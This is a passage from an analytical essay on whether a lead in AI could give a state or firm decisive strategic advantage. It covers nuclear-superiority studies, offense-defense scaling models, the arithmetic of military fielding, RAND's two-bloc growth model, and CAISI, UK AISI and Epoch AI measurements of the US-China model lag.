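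Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, which examined more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001. In each, a state demanded that another change its behaviour and threatened force if it refused. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a threat works best if the challenger could seize what it wants or could carry out the threat with little damage to its own interests. Nuclear weapons are poor tools for both, since they destroy territory instead of capturing it, and using them would seriously damage the user's interests.

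The two results do not directly contradict each other. Kroenig asked whether having more nuclear weapons helps when both sides have them, while Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether having any helps a state make demands, including against states that have none. The second result is harder to reconcile with the view that an unmatched capability brings obedience. Many of the targets could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, yet nuclear states were no better at coercing them than non-nuclear states were.

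The title of *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev's reply to the debate, suggests another possible explanation. States with large arsenals also tend to have weapons that are harder to destroy, so in a study that counts warheads, an effect of being able to retaliate may look like an effect of superiority. If so, the result would support a threshold rather than a gap or a ratio.

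Both 2013 studies also face the problem that states choose their crises. If weaker states usually give way before a dispute becomes serious, the serious disputes will be those in which the weaker state cares unusually strongly, and the stronger state will seem to gain little from its strength. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, argue that most studies on both sides fail to account adequately for this selection, and that both sides have therefore drawn unwarranted conclusions. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested for selection effects and got the same result, but a test can correct only for the kinds of selection it models.

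Earlier research on whether nuclear superiority helps in a crisis had found anything from no effect to a substantial one. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) attributes this to differences between the crises themselves. Superiority may help in some crises but not in others, so the answer depends on which cases and methods a researcher picks.

Even on the most favourable reading, Kroenig's result concerns only who gives way in a particular dispute. Winning such a dispute falls far short of domination, because the losing state remains independent and keeps its weapons. No nuclear power has ever used superiority to take control of another.

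### When equal growth favours attack and then defence

Raising both sides' investment by the same proportion can change who wins, even though the ratio stays the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied this effect in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* and objected to the common practice of describing the balance between attack and defence with a single number. An attacker who needs to spend three times as much as a defender who has spent 1 million dollars might need to spend more or less than three times as much as one who has spent 2 million.

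The first model is of an invasion. The defender spreads its troops evenly along a border because it does not know where the attack will come, while the attacker concentrates its troops at a few points. Suppose the border has ten points, at most 1,000 soldiers from each side can fight at each point, and the attacker loses two soldiers for each defender it overcomes.

| Soldiers on each side | Points attacked | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through |
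|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 400 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 500 | 0 |

The two armies are equal in every row, but growth in both helps the attacker at first and the defender later. When the armies are small, the attacker can find a thinly held point and send its soldiers through. When they are large, the defender has enough troops everywhere. Once the defender has 5,000 soldiers, even an attacker with 50,000 could not break through, because it could bring only 1,000 to each point and would lose them all. This is a true blocking level, which an attacker cannot overcome at any ratio without a change in tactics or technology.

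Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the mechanism with the Allied landings in Normandy in 1944. The Allies deceived the Germans about where they would land, so the Germans had to spread their forces among several plausible sites. Even so, the Allies struggled, and parts of one beach became so crowded that more soldiers would hardly have helped. If both sides had had much larger forces, the Germans could have defended every plausible site more comfortably.

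The second model concerns *zero days*, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. If a system has N flaws, and the attacker and defender each find flaws at random,

expected zero days = flaws the attacker finds × share of flaws the defender misses

For a system with 100 flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero days if the attacker finds as many | Zero days if the attacker makes twice the effort |
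|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At low levels, twice the effort gives the attacker twice as many zero days. Once the defender has found 90 of 100 flaws, twice the effort gives the attacker only one more zero day. A capability ratio of 2 can therefore be a large advantage at one stage of progress and almost none at another.

AI could move both sides along this path by making flaws much easier to find. In the model, a leader's best opportunity comes in the middle, when its systems can find many flaws and the follower has not yet repaired most of its own. But the defender has to find nearly every flaw, since a single zero day in the right place may be enough for an attacker. In the model, developers also add no new flaws while the search goes on. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defenders will gain in the long run only if they find most of the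 flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. Defenders would do better than in the table if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws.

The pattern depends on four conditions: fully covering a point protects it, the defender can eventually cover every point, attackers find gaps before then, and an attack that fails at every point fails as a whole. If the second condition does not hold, more investment on both sides may keep favouring the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the second condition might hold for defence against swarms of drones, because drones can hover, coordinate and deal with several attackers in turn, but they consider this far from certain.

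The model omits much of what would give a leader a decisive strategic advantage if it acted during a window. Following earlier scholars, Garfinkel and Dafoe treat the benefit of striking first as a separate matter. They also allow only a single round, so the attacker cannot exploit an early success and the defender cannot recover from an early failure.

### Whether a leader could escape retaliation

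Missile defence is the case in which Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth to keep helping the attacker. They consider a warship that fires the same number of interceptors at each incoming missile. If each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its target, and each missile that gets through has a chance Q of hitting the ship, then

expected hits = Q × missiles × (1 − P)<sup>interceptors per missile</sup>

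Suppose P is 0.8, Q is 0.9 and the ship fires two interceptors at each missile. On average, 3.6 of 100 missiles will hit, and 36 of 1,000 will hit, even though the ship still has two interceptors for each missile. To keep the number of hits from growing, the ship would have to surround itself with a complete wall of interceptors, which would get in each other's way.

The same arithmetic applies to a leader that wants to attack a nuclear power and then shoot down the missiles fired in reply. Here the follower fires the missiles, so larger forces on both sides make retaliation more certain. A follower can therefore stay safe while falling further behind in total weapons, provided the leader does not gain many more interceptors per missile or much better interceptors.

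A leader with advanced AI might instead try to destroy the weapons before launch, perhaps by using sensor data to track submarines and mobile launchers. Even if it destroyed 99 percent of an arsenal the size of the Soviet one in 1975, about 190 warheads would remain. The follower could respond to better tracking with decoys and more launchers, or by preparing to fire as soon as it detected an attack. Kristensen and Norris estimated in 2013 that the United States and Russia kept about 1,800 warheads ready to launch within 5 to 15 minutes of an order. A leader whose AI systems were years ahead could therefore still have only minutes to carry out a disarming strike.

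But large numbers protect the follower only if its weapons fail independently. If every launch order passed through the same communications network, an attacker who disabled it could stop 19,055 warheads as easily as five. Better tracking and interceptors would have to overcome each weapon separately, so their success would depend on how many weapons the follower had. An AI system that found a weakness shared by the whole arsenal could give its owner a decisive advantage without any superiority in weapons.

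## The view that adoption and use decide, whatever the capability lead

On this view, the winner is whoever puts AI to work sooner and more widely, even with somewhat weaker models. A better model, like knowledge of a weakness in a rival's defences, gives an actor no power until the actor can use it. Before an army can use a model, engineers have to connect it to existing equipment, soldiers have to learn what it can do, and officials have to approve the purchase. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argued in 2026 that the American lead in models is "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint" because it lasts months while armed forces take years to absorb AI.

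### The arithmetic of fielding

Call the time between having a model and having it in general use the *fielding time*. Then

lead in the field = lead in models + follower's fielding time − leader's fielding time

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Suppose the leader needs 36 months to put a new model into use and the follower needs 24. If the follower builds an equally good model seven months after the leader, it will have that model in use by month 31, five months before the leader.

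Equal delays in adoption would leave the seven-month lead intact, just as equal times to build a weapon would. When the delays are long, a small difference in adoption speed is enough to cancel the lead.

| Leader's fielding time | Follower's fielding time that cancels a seven-month lead | How much less time the follower needs |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 29 months | 19% |
| 24 months | 17 months | 29% |
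| 12 months | 5 months | 58% |
| 6 months | None | Impossible |

The calculation treats fielding as something an army does once. Much of the delay may come from fielding the first system, when the army has to buy equipment, write rules and train people. If both sides could then swap in a new model within a month, the follower would be ahead only from month 31 to month 36, and the leader's seven-month lead would count again afterwards. The Pentagon has set itself roughly this goal, though it has not shown that it can meet it by giving the order. Captain Kyle Dotterrer notes in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that staff have been told to integrate commercial models within thirty days of their public release.

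### Why some armed forces adopt faster

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, attributes differences in fielding times to *adoption capacity*. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power* summarizes his book, which argues that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs enough money to buy or build the technology and an organization that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. Great powers usually have the money. One lesson of the book, according to the consultancy Scrum Inc., is that they will spend enormous sums on innovations that do not require them to rethink what they do. A newcomer with less to reorganize can therefore overtake the inventor.

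The aircraft carrier shows that a country can invent a technology and still lose the lead in using it. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918. By the early 1940s the American and Japanese navies were massing carriers as their main striking force, while Britain had mostly planned to use its own to support battleships. For most of the years between the wars, the British air force controlled the aircraft on the navy's carriers, which is the sort of organizational obstacle Horowitz has in mind. But Britain also had different needs, since it expected to fight partly in narrow seas within reach of land-based aircraft. It is therefore unclear from this case how much of the loss was due to organization.

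Horowitz applied the argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), which compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a particular weapon. Such technologies have many uses and many developers. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects this to limit the first-mover advantage in most applications. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he worried that American companies would make the breakthroughs while the American government fell behind in using them, and that China might make them later but adopt them faster.

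Several writers in 2026 made the same diagnosis. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, describes the American problem in military AI as institutional rather than technological. Dotterrer gives the example of the US Army, which trains officers as AI specialists and then promotes them less often than their peers. The programme takes up the years when they would normally complete the assignments required for promotion. China's system of *military-civil fusion*, by contrast, aims to move commercial technology into military use with few obstacles. Dotterrer's evidence for China mostly concerns the design of its institutions, which is weaker than evidence of what its forces use.

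The best recent evidence for this view is Ukraine's campaign against Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Clark, Patt and Crone describe how a small Ukrainian force kept the fleet out of open water and destroyed ships in defended ports. It did this without a wonder weapon, by changing its equipment and tactics between engagements faster than Russia could respond. The campaign is strong evidence that adaptation can block a more powerful enemy, but much weaker evidence that fast adopters can dominate, because Ukraine denied Russia the use of a sea without gaining control over Russia itself.

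### Why diffusion matters more for general-purpose technologies

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a similar argument about whole economies in the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. A *general-purpose technology* is one that almost any industry can use. Ding said on a podcast of the think tank ECIPE (2025) that AI is such a technology, unlike electric vehicles or quantum technology, because essentially every sector of the economy could use it. Most of the gain therefore comes from ordinary firms, which need many competent engineers more than a few brilliant inventors. Ding told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the leading countries in past industrial revolutions were those that spread the newest inventions across the economy, not necessarily those that monopolized them.

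Ding's main evidence is the American rise past Britain in the late nineteenth century. In his account, the United States got ahead because machine tools, and the mass-production methods that went with them, spread through its factories, not because it dominated the most innovative industries, such as chemicals. In the reverse case, Japanese companies led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread more widely through the American economy.

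These are only a few cases, and the countries also differed in other ways. The cases took decades, and in a newspaper interview reposted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding predicted that a "diffusion marathon" of that length would decide the contest over AI. A rival that can see it is losing such a long contest has time to respond, and even the winner of the earlier contest did not come close to world domination. Ding's argument is better evidence about which country will be richest than about decisive strategic advantage.

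People who agree that adoption is decisive still disagree about who is ahead. According to CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China because more of its universities meet a basic standard in training AI engineers. The Cipher Brief suggests the United States is behind, citing a Stanford ranking that puts it 24th in AI adoption, at 28 percent, against 61 percent in Singapore. But the United States has more than fifty times Singapore's population, so at those rates it would have more than twenty times as many users.

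### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Neither Ding nor Horowitz says whether a lead in adoption tends to grow. Sytsma addresses this with the two-bloc model that RAND published in February 2026. Sytsma defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a state of competition in which an early lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

The model has a technology lead *x*, a deployment lead *z* and a hardware lead *h*. Each is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so all three are ratios and not absolute gaps. Once the leader's head start is over, and while it has enough hardware for all the AI it wants to deploy, the leads change as follows:

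dx/dt = λ<sub>x</sub>x + βz

dz/dt = λ<sub>z</sub>z + ρx

dh/dt = λ<sub>h</sub>h + μy

Here *y* is the income lead, which equals x + z if investment adjusts quickly. The three λs describe how each lead would change by itself. For example, a λ<sub>x</sub> of −0.14 means that copying would halve the technology lead every five years. The other three parameters connect the leads. Wider use produces experience that improves the technology (β), better technology spreads more widely (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ).

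Suppose that λ<sub>x</sub> and λ<sub>z</sub> are both negative, so that each lead would die away on its own. For both to hold steady instead, βz must equal −λ<sub>x</sub>x and ρx must equal −λ<sub>z</sub>z. Multiplying these two conditions gives βρ = λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub>. The leads therefore grow if

βρ > λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub>

and shrink if βρ is smaller. Sytsma calls the growing case a *development flywheel*. It needs no intelligence explosion, which in the model means a positive λ<sub>x</sub>, so that better AI speeds up the leader's own AI research.

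If hardware is scarce, the leader can use only as much AI as its chips and data centres allow. The hardware lead then takes the place of the deployment lead in the first equation and in income, and the leads grow if

βμ > λ<sub>x</sub>(λ<sub>h</sub> + μ)

Sytsma gives parameter values for several illustrative scenarios. Putting four of them into the two conditions shows how much hardware can matter.

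| Scenario | βρ | λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub> | Lead with ample hardware | βμ | λ<sub>x</sub>(λ<sub>h</sub> + μ) | Lead with scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.063 | Shrinks | 0.0005 | 0.060 | Shrinks |
| Stable gap | 0.080 | 0.023 | Grows | 0.010 | 0.015 | Shrinks |
| Development flywheel | 0.810 | 0.040 | Grows | 0.090 | 0.020 | Grows |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.010 | −0.010 | Grows | 0.015 | 0.005 | Grows |

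In the "stable gap" scenario, only a shortage of chips stops the lead from growing. In the flywheel scenario, the technology lead would halve every three and a half years by itself, but learning from use outweighs this decline.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly drawn parameters. In about half the runs, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In about a fifth, the lead faded. In the rest, the two incomes diverged, but so slowly that the leader was on average only 30 percent richer after twenty years.

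The length of the head start had little effect on whether the lead died away. With fast investment, the lead died away in 20 percent of runs with a three-month head start and 22 percent of runs with a two-year one. But the longer head start raised the share of hundredfold outcomes from 46 to 62 percent. In the model, the feedbacks determine whether the leader stays ahead, though a time lead affects how far ahead it gets.

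These shares are not probabilities, because they depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. The range for λ<sub>x</sub> runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in about five-eighths of the runs, and a positive value guarantees divergence. The upper limit comes from estimates that automated research could make software progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma takes a fourfold speed-up and then assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology lead and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. With software already improving at a rate of 1.4 a year, this gives

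λ<sub>x</sub> = 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

The ranges for β and ρ, both 0 to 1, are even less certain, and Sytsma acknowledges that these effects have no empirical precedent. The product βρ averages 0.25, more than twice the largest value λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub> can take when both are negative. With ample hardware, the chosen ranges therefore favour divergence before the simulation starts.

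Despite this, adoption rarely led to extreme dominance by itself. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold income ratio, 1,942 had a positive λ<sub>x</sub>, meaning that better AI sped up AI research. Reinvestment of income in hardware was the cause in 80 others, and the flywheel in only two. These 82 were just 5 percent of the roughly 1,500 runs in which better AI did not speed up AI research. They also took longer to reach the hundredfold ratio, with a median of 14.5 years against about 10, according to Sytsma's summary of the results. When followers placed strong restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware, starting once it was five times as rich, they prevented a hundredfold ratio in 93 percent of these cases, but in only 12 percent of those with a positive λ<sub>x</sub>.

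The simulations also leave out the case that matters most for the adoption view, a follower with worse technology but wider use, because the leader's head start always leaves it level or ahead in all three areas. The equations allow such a case. Suppose hardware is ample, λ<sub>x</sub> and λ<sub>z</sub> are both −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.3. If the leader's technology is 1.5 times as good but the follower deploys 1.8 times as much AI, the follower's income is about 1.2 times the leader's at the start, 1.4 times after seven years and 2.1 times after fourteen. The follower eventually has the better technology too. If the leader's technology were instead 1.8 times as good and the follower deployed 1.5 times as much AI, the leader would win. With these settings, the side with the larger proportional lead prevails, and deployment would count for more if β were larger than ρ.

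Whether β is large in reality is an open question. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a US congressional commission, describes a loop of this kind in China, where cheap, openly published models attract users whose improvements attract more users. Developers had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. That number shows very wide use, but not how much the use improved Alibaba's next model. American developers can learn from the variants too, since they are often public.

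The model traces income rather than power. It also has only two blocs, so it cannot show whether other countries would combine against the richer one.

### How fast adoption could become

Defenders of a lead in models reply that these delays come from an era of slow, physical technology. Software does spread faster than hardware. Sytsma sets the model's parameters using smartphones, which took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent adoption, and chip plants, which take 2.5 to 6.5 years just to build. AI models can spread much faster than either. Gradient Flow's *The Real AI Race* reports that many Chinese hospitals had integrated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek within weeks of their release in January 2025. Low prices also help. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), one executive said that cheaper models good enough for routine work can cost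 up to 50 times less than the best ones.

But the hospital reports describe models being installed within weeks, not changes in how patients are treated. The military evidence is similarly mixed. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military*, which draws on interviews with American and Ukrainian military experts, finds that AI plays a growing role in intelligence analysis and decision support, but expects autonomous drones and other physical systems to be harder. A War on the Rocks article reports that staff of Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, say it has sped up targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day, compared with 13,000 strikes over a recent 38-day campaign. Even so, the article argues that broad use across the military matters more than fielding the most advanced system first, and that the Pentagon still lacks the staff, policies and infrastructure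 for such broad use.

Cyber operations might take hardly any time to field, because a developer can run an attack from its own data centre without retraining an army. Axios reports that in May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. If the leader took one month to prepare an attack, it would still have five to eleven months before a follower could copy the attack, even if the follower needed no time to field it. Horowitz doubted in the ChinaTalk interview that anyone could simply switch on such an attack. He pointed out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, was very hard to achieve, and that important networks face constant testing. His objection is now somewhat weaker, because it rests on how much skilled human work an attack requires, and AI systems increasingly do that work.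 It remains conjecture that cyberattacks alone could subdue a major power.

AI could also speed up adoption, by writing the software that connects a model to old equipment or by making the equipment easier to use. A little evidence for this comes from Ukraine. Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of *The Economist*, said in the same interview that average drone pilots hit their targets perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the time, but that with AI guidance over the last stretch of the flight, the rate was above 80 percent after about half an hour of training. The example also supports the adoption view, because the AI was only a narrow tool for recognizing objects, yet its wide use changed the fighting more than a better system in a laboratory could have.

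The larger claim, that advanced AI would compress years of military reform into months, is a forecast. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, writes that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if current trends hold, and that this would transform geopolitics. Such a system might redesign an army's procedures in a day, but it could not by itself make a legislature pass a budget or generals trust its advice. Horowitz traces much of the American delay to bureaucracy, budgeting and relations with Congress.

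An AI company can avoid all of these obstacles by applying a new model to its own research on the day training ends, since this involves no army, customer or legislature. This process underlies a positive λ<sub>x</sub>, and so nearly all the extreme outcomes in Sytsma's simulations. The adoption view is therefore strongest when better AI speeds up AI research only slightly, and weakest when a company uses its models mainly in-house.

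### Measuring fielded capability

Fielding delays can reverse all three measures of a lead. Suppose capability doubles every six months, and each side keeps replacing its systems with newer ones after the same delays as before, 36 months for the leader and 24 for the follower. If the leader's best model is at 100, the comparison is:

| | Best models | Systems in use |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's capability | 100 | 1.6 |
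| Follower's capability | 45 | 2.8 |
| Leader's time lead | 7 months | −5 months |
| Capability ratio | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| Absolute gap | 55 | −1.2 |

An analyst therefore has to apply each measure to fielded capability as well as to the best model. Fielded capability also depends on how many systems are in use. If the leader had four times as many systems as the follower and their work added up, the leader would be ahead in total by 6.3 to 2.8, even though each of its systems was older.

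The relevant column depends on the action and may differ between the two sides. A developer that attacks computer networks from its own data centre uses its best model. The defender has to install repairs on every machine that matters, so it depends on what it has fielded. If a follower received an equally good model seven months later and then needed a year to repair its networks with it, it would be exposed for nineteen months. The follower's slow adoption would then increase the leader's advantage in models.

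## What measured leads between AI developers look like on each measure

Most published comparisons of AI developers test models before anyone has deployed them, and most are between Chinese and American models. In 2026, estimates of the Chinese lag ranged from about two months to nine months, and one report put the gap at 3 percent. Many of these figures describe nearly the same lead using different tests or scales.

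### From test scores to months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese *open-weight* model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. CAISI (2026) used the S-shaped curve described earlier to relate a model's chance of solving a task to the model's capability and the task's difficulty. It estimated all the capabilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best fit the results from 16 tests and 35 models. A model that solves tasks few others can solve gets a high capability, and a task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty. CAISI gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and expressed each model's capability in Elo points.

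Epoch AI's index works similarly, but it uses each model's overall score on a test instead of its result on each task.

Both organizations use these scores to calculate the backward-looking lag, or how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. Epoch AI did this for each day since 2023 on which both countries had a score, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, then drops suddenly. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. A figure for a single date therefore depends heavily on how recently the follower released a model, so an average over many months is more informative.

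### DeepSeek V4 Pro against GPT-5.5

CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, at 1,260. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out roughly eight months earlier.

| Measure | GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Time lead | About 8 months |
| Gap in rating | 460 Elo points |
| Ratio of the odds of solving a given task | 12 to 14 |
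| Gap on PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 34 percentage points (78% against 44%) |
| Gap on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 6 percentage points (96% against 90%) |
| Gap on PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics) | None (96% each) |

The ratio of odds is a range because CAISI has described its scale in two slightly different ways. According to its page on DeepSeek, 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so 460 points multiply them by 3<sup>2.3</sup>, or 12.5. According to its later reports, 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so 460 points multiply them by 14.1. Either way, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has a 50 percent chance of solving.

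Apart from one mathematics test on which GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent, no test in the comparison shows odds that far apart. Even on the cybersecurity test, where GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent and DeepSeek's model 32 percent, the ratio of their odds is only about five. One reason is that a test mixes tasks of very different difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are so easy that the weaker model solves 99 percent of them, and half are so hard that it solves 1 percent. It scores 50 percent overall. A model with 12.5 times the odds on every task would score only 56 percent, because it has almost nothing to gain on the easy tasks and still fails most of the hard ones. A small gap in test scores can therefore hide a large difference in how often two models solve tasks of intermediate difficulty.

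If the American frontier gained the 460 points in eight months, it advanced about 57 points a month, and its best model's odds of solving a given task doubled about every two months.

### Why other figures are smaller

DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. Statistical error cannot explain the difference between two months and eight. Each of CAISI's ratings has a margin of error of 28 points, so the difference between two ratings has a margin of about 40 points, which is less than a month of progress at the pace above.

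The choice of tests explains much more. In CAISI's own results, DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on four of nine tests, one in science and three in mathematics, and came within five points on two others. It was 14 to 17 points behind on the remaining three. A developer who left out those three could reasonably call the two models equal, yet DeepSeek's model is about 200 points lower on CAISI's overall rating.

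DeepSeek's model did badly on three tests, two of which use tasks that are not public. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. DeepSeek's model may also be weaker at the kinds of work those tests cover. CAISI is part of the US government, a rival of China's, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes its figure more credible than one based on tests the developer selected. Still, someone who only wanted help with mathematics would lose very little by using DeepSeek's model.

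Percentages make the gap look smaller still. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. A gap that small is compatible with a lag of many months:

- On CAISI's three mathematics tests, DeepSeek's model averaged 96 percent and GPT-5.5 averaged 98 percent.
- On Epoch AI's index in April 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, a difference of 5 percent.
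- In CAISI's ratings, DeepSeek's model is 37 percent below GPT-5.5.

The first of these figures is small mainly because the tests have a maximum score. The other two depend on where the scale's designers put zero, so neither measures how much weaker the Chinese model is.

### One model, six lags

The next leading Chinese model was GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June 2026. Z.ai placed the model's capability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7, then two months old, and the newer Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as good at cybersecurity as Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

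Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested the model in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks and a set of longer, multi-step exercises. With yaroslavvb's general index, discussed earlier under backward-looking lags, that makes six estimates for the same model.

| Source | What it tested | American model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
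| Z.ai | Mainly coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | All subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI | Long cybersecurity exercises | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The two government institutes find nearly the same lag in cybersecurity when they use short tasks. The longer exercises give a longer lag, and a plan to dominate a rival would presumably be more like them than like a list of short questions. However, UK AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it has fewer of these exercises. It also cannot tell whether a model stops partway because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it cannot keep to a long plan.

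### A shorter lag with a wider gap

UK AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so its range of 4 to 7 months suggests that open-weight models were catching up. But in April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 appeared, two American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity scores that UK AISI had ever seen.

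When a leader makes a sudden jump, the absolute gap widens at once, but the backward-looking lag does not change. GLM-5.2 had reached the level of February's best models, so it was four months behind whether the leaders had since improved a little or a lot. It scored 21 and 39 percent on CAISI's two main cybersecurity tests, while Mythos Preview scored 57 and 66 percent. UK AISI warns that the shorter lag does not predict whether open-weight models will match the April jumps as quickly. If they take much longer, the lag will grow month by month, and a government that watches only the lag will learn late that its rival has fallen behind.

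The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. On 22 July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that China's advances were putting more pressure on American rivals. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which placed the model ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the best American models.

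| Cybersecurity score | Kimi K3 | Best American models | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a 32-step exercise | 17 | 28.5 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| Attempts out of 10 that completed the exercise | 1 | 6 or 7 | 5 or 6 | 6 or 7 |
| Tasks out of 41 on which the model reached the top level of a second test | 0 | 20 on average | 20 | Undefined |

The ratio rises as the standard gets stricter. The best American models make less than twice as much average progress as Kimi K3, but on the top level of the second test they succeed about half the time and Kimi K3 never does. For people who think decisive advantage depends on reaching a threshold, the bottom row matters most, because only the American models could carry out an action that requires the top level. But Kimi K3 completed the whole exercise once in ten attempts, and a follower that can make many attempts may need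 only one success. These preliminary tests also covered only cybersecurity, so they don't refute the claim that Chinese models had nearly caught up in other subjects.

### Averages, and the figures from autumn 2026

Over longer periods the lag looks more stable. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and never by less than four. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are not, so the lag of open-weight models is a reasonable substitute where nobody has compared the countries directly.

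From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind on Epoch AI's index, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The gap was 8 points, about the same as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. But OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so four months seems too short an estimate of the lag.

The difference comes mostly from how Epoch AI handles uncertainty. It repeatedly recalculated the index with randomly resampled test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead at least 5 percent of the time. The four-month figure therefore reflects when an open-weight model might have caught up. If Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag would be six months, which is closer to how long it probably took.

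Later comparisons fall near the top of this range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result in which GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on a cybersecurity index, was six to seven months behind. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on *distillation*, the practice of training one model on another's answers.

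The tests and models differ, so these figures do not establish that the lag grew during 2026. They also provide little evidence that it was disappearing.

An American company that hoped to dominate everyone else would have had a much shorter lead over its domestic competitors than the United States had over China. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was about 3 points ahead of the best models from Google and Anthropic and 4 points ahead of Meta's. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, these gaps equal two to three months. The margins of error are larger than the gaps, so the companies' order is uncertain.

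### Why the hardware lead is so much larger

Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, a ratio of about 14. This compares two sites rather than two countries, but the national estimates from Wang and Parrack, seven and nine times, are also large.

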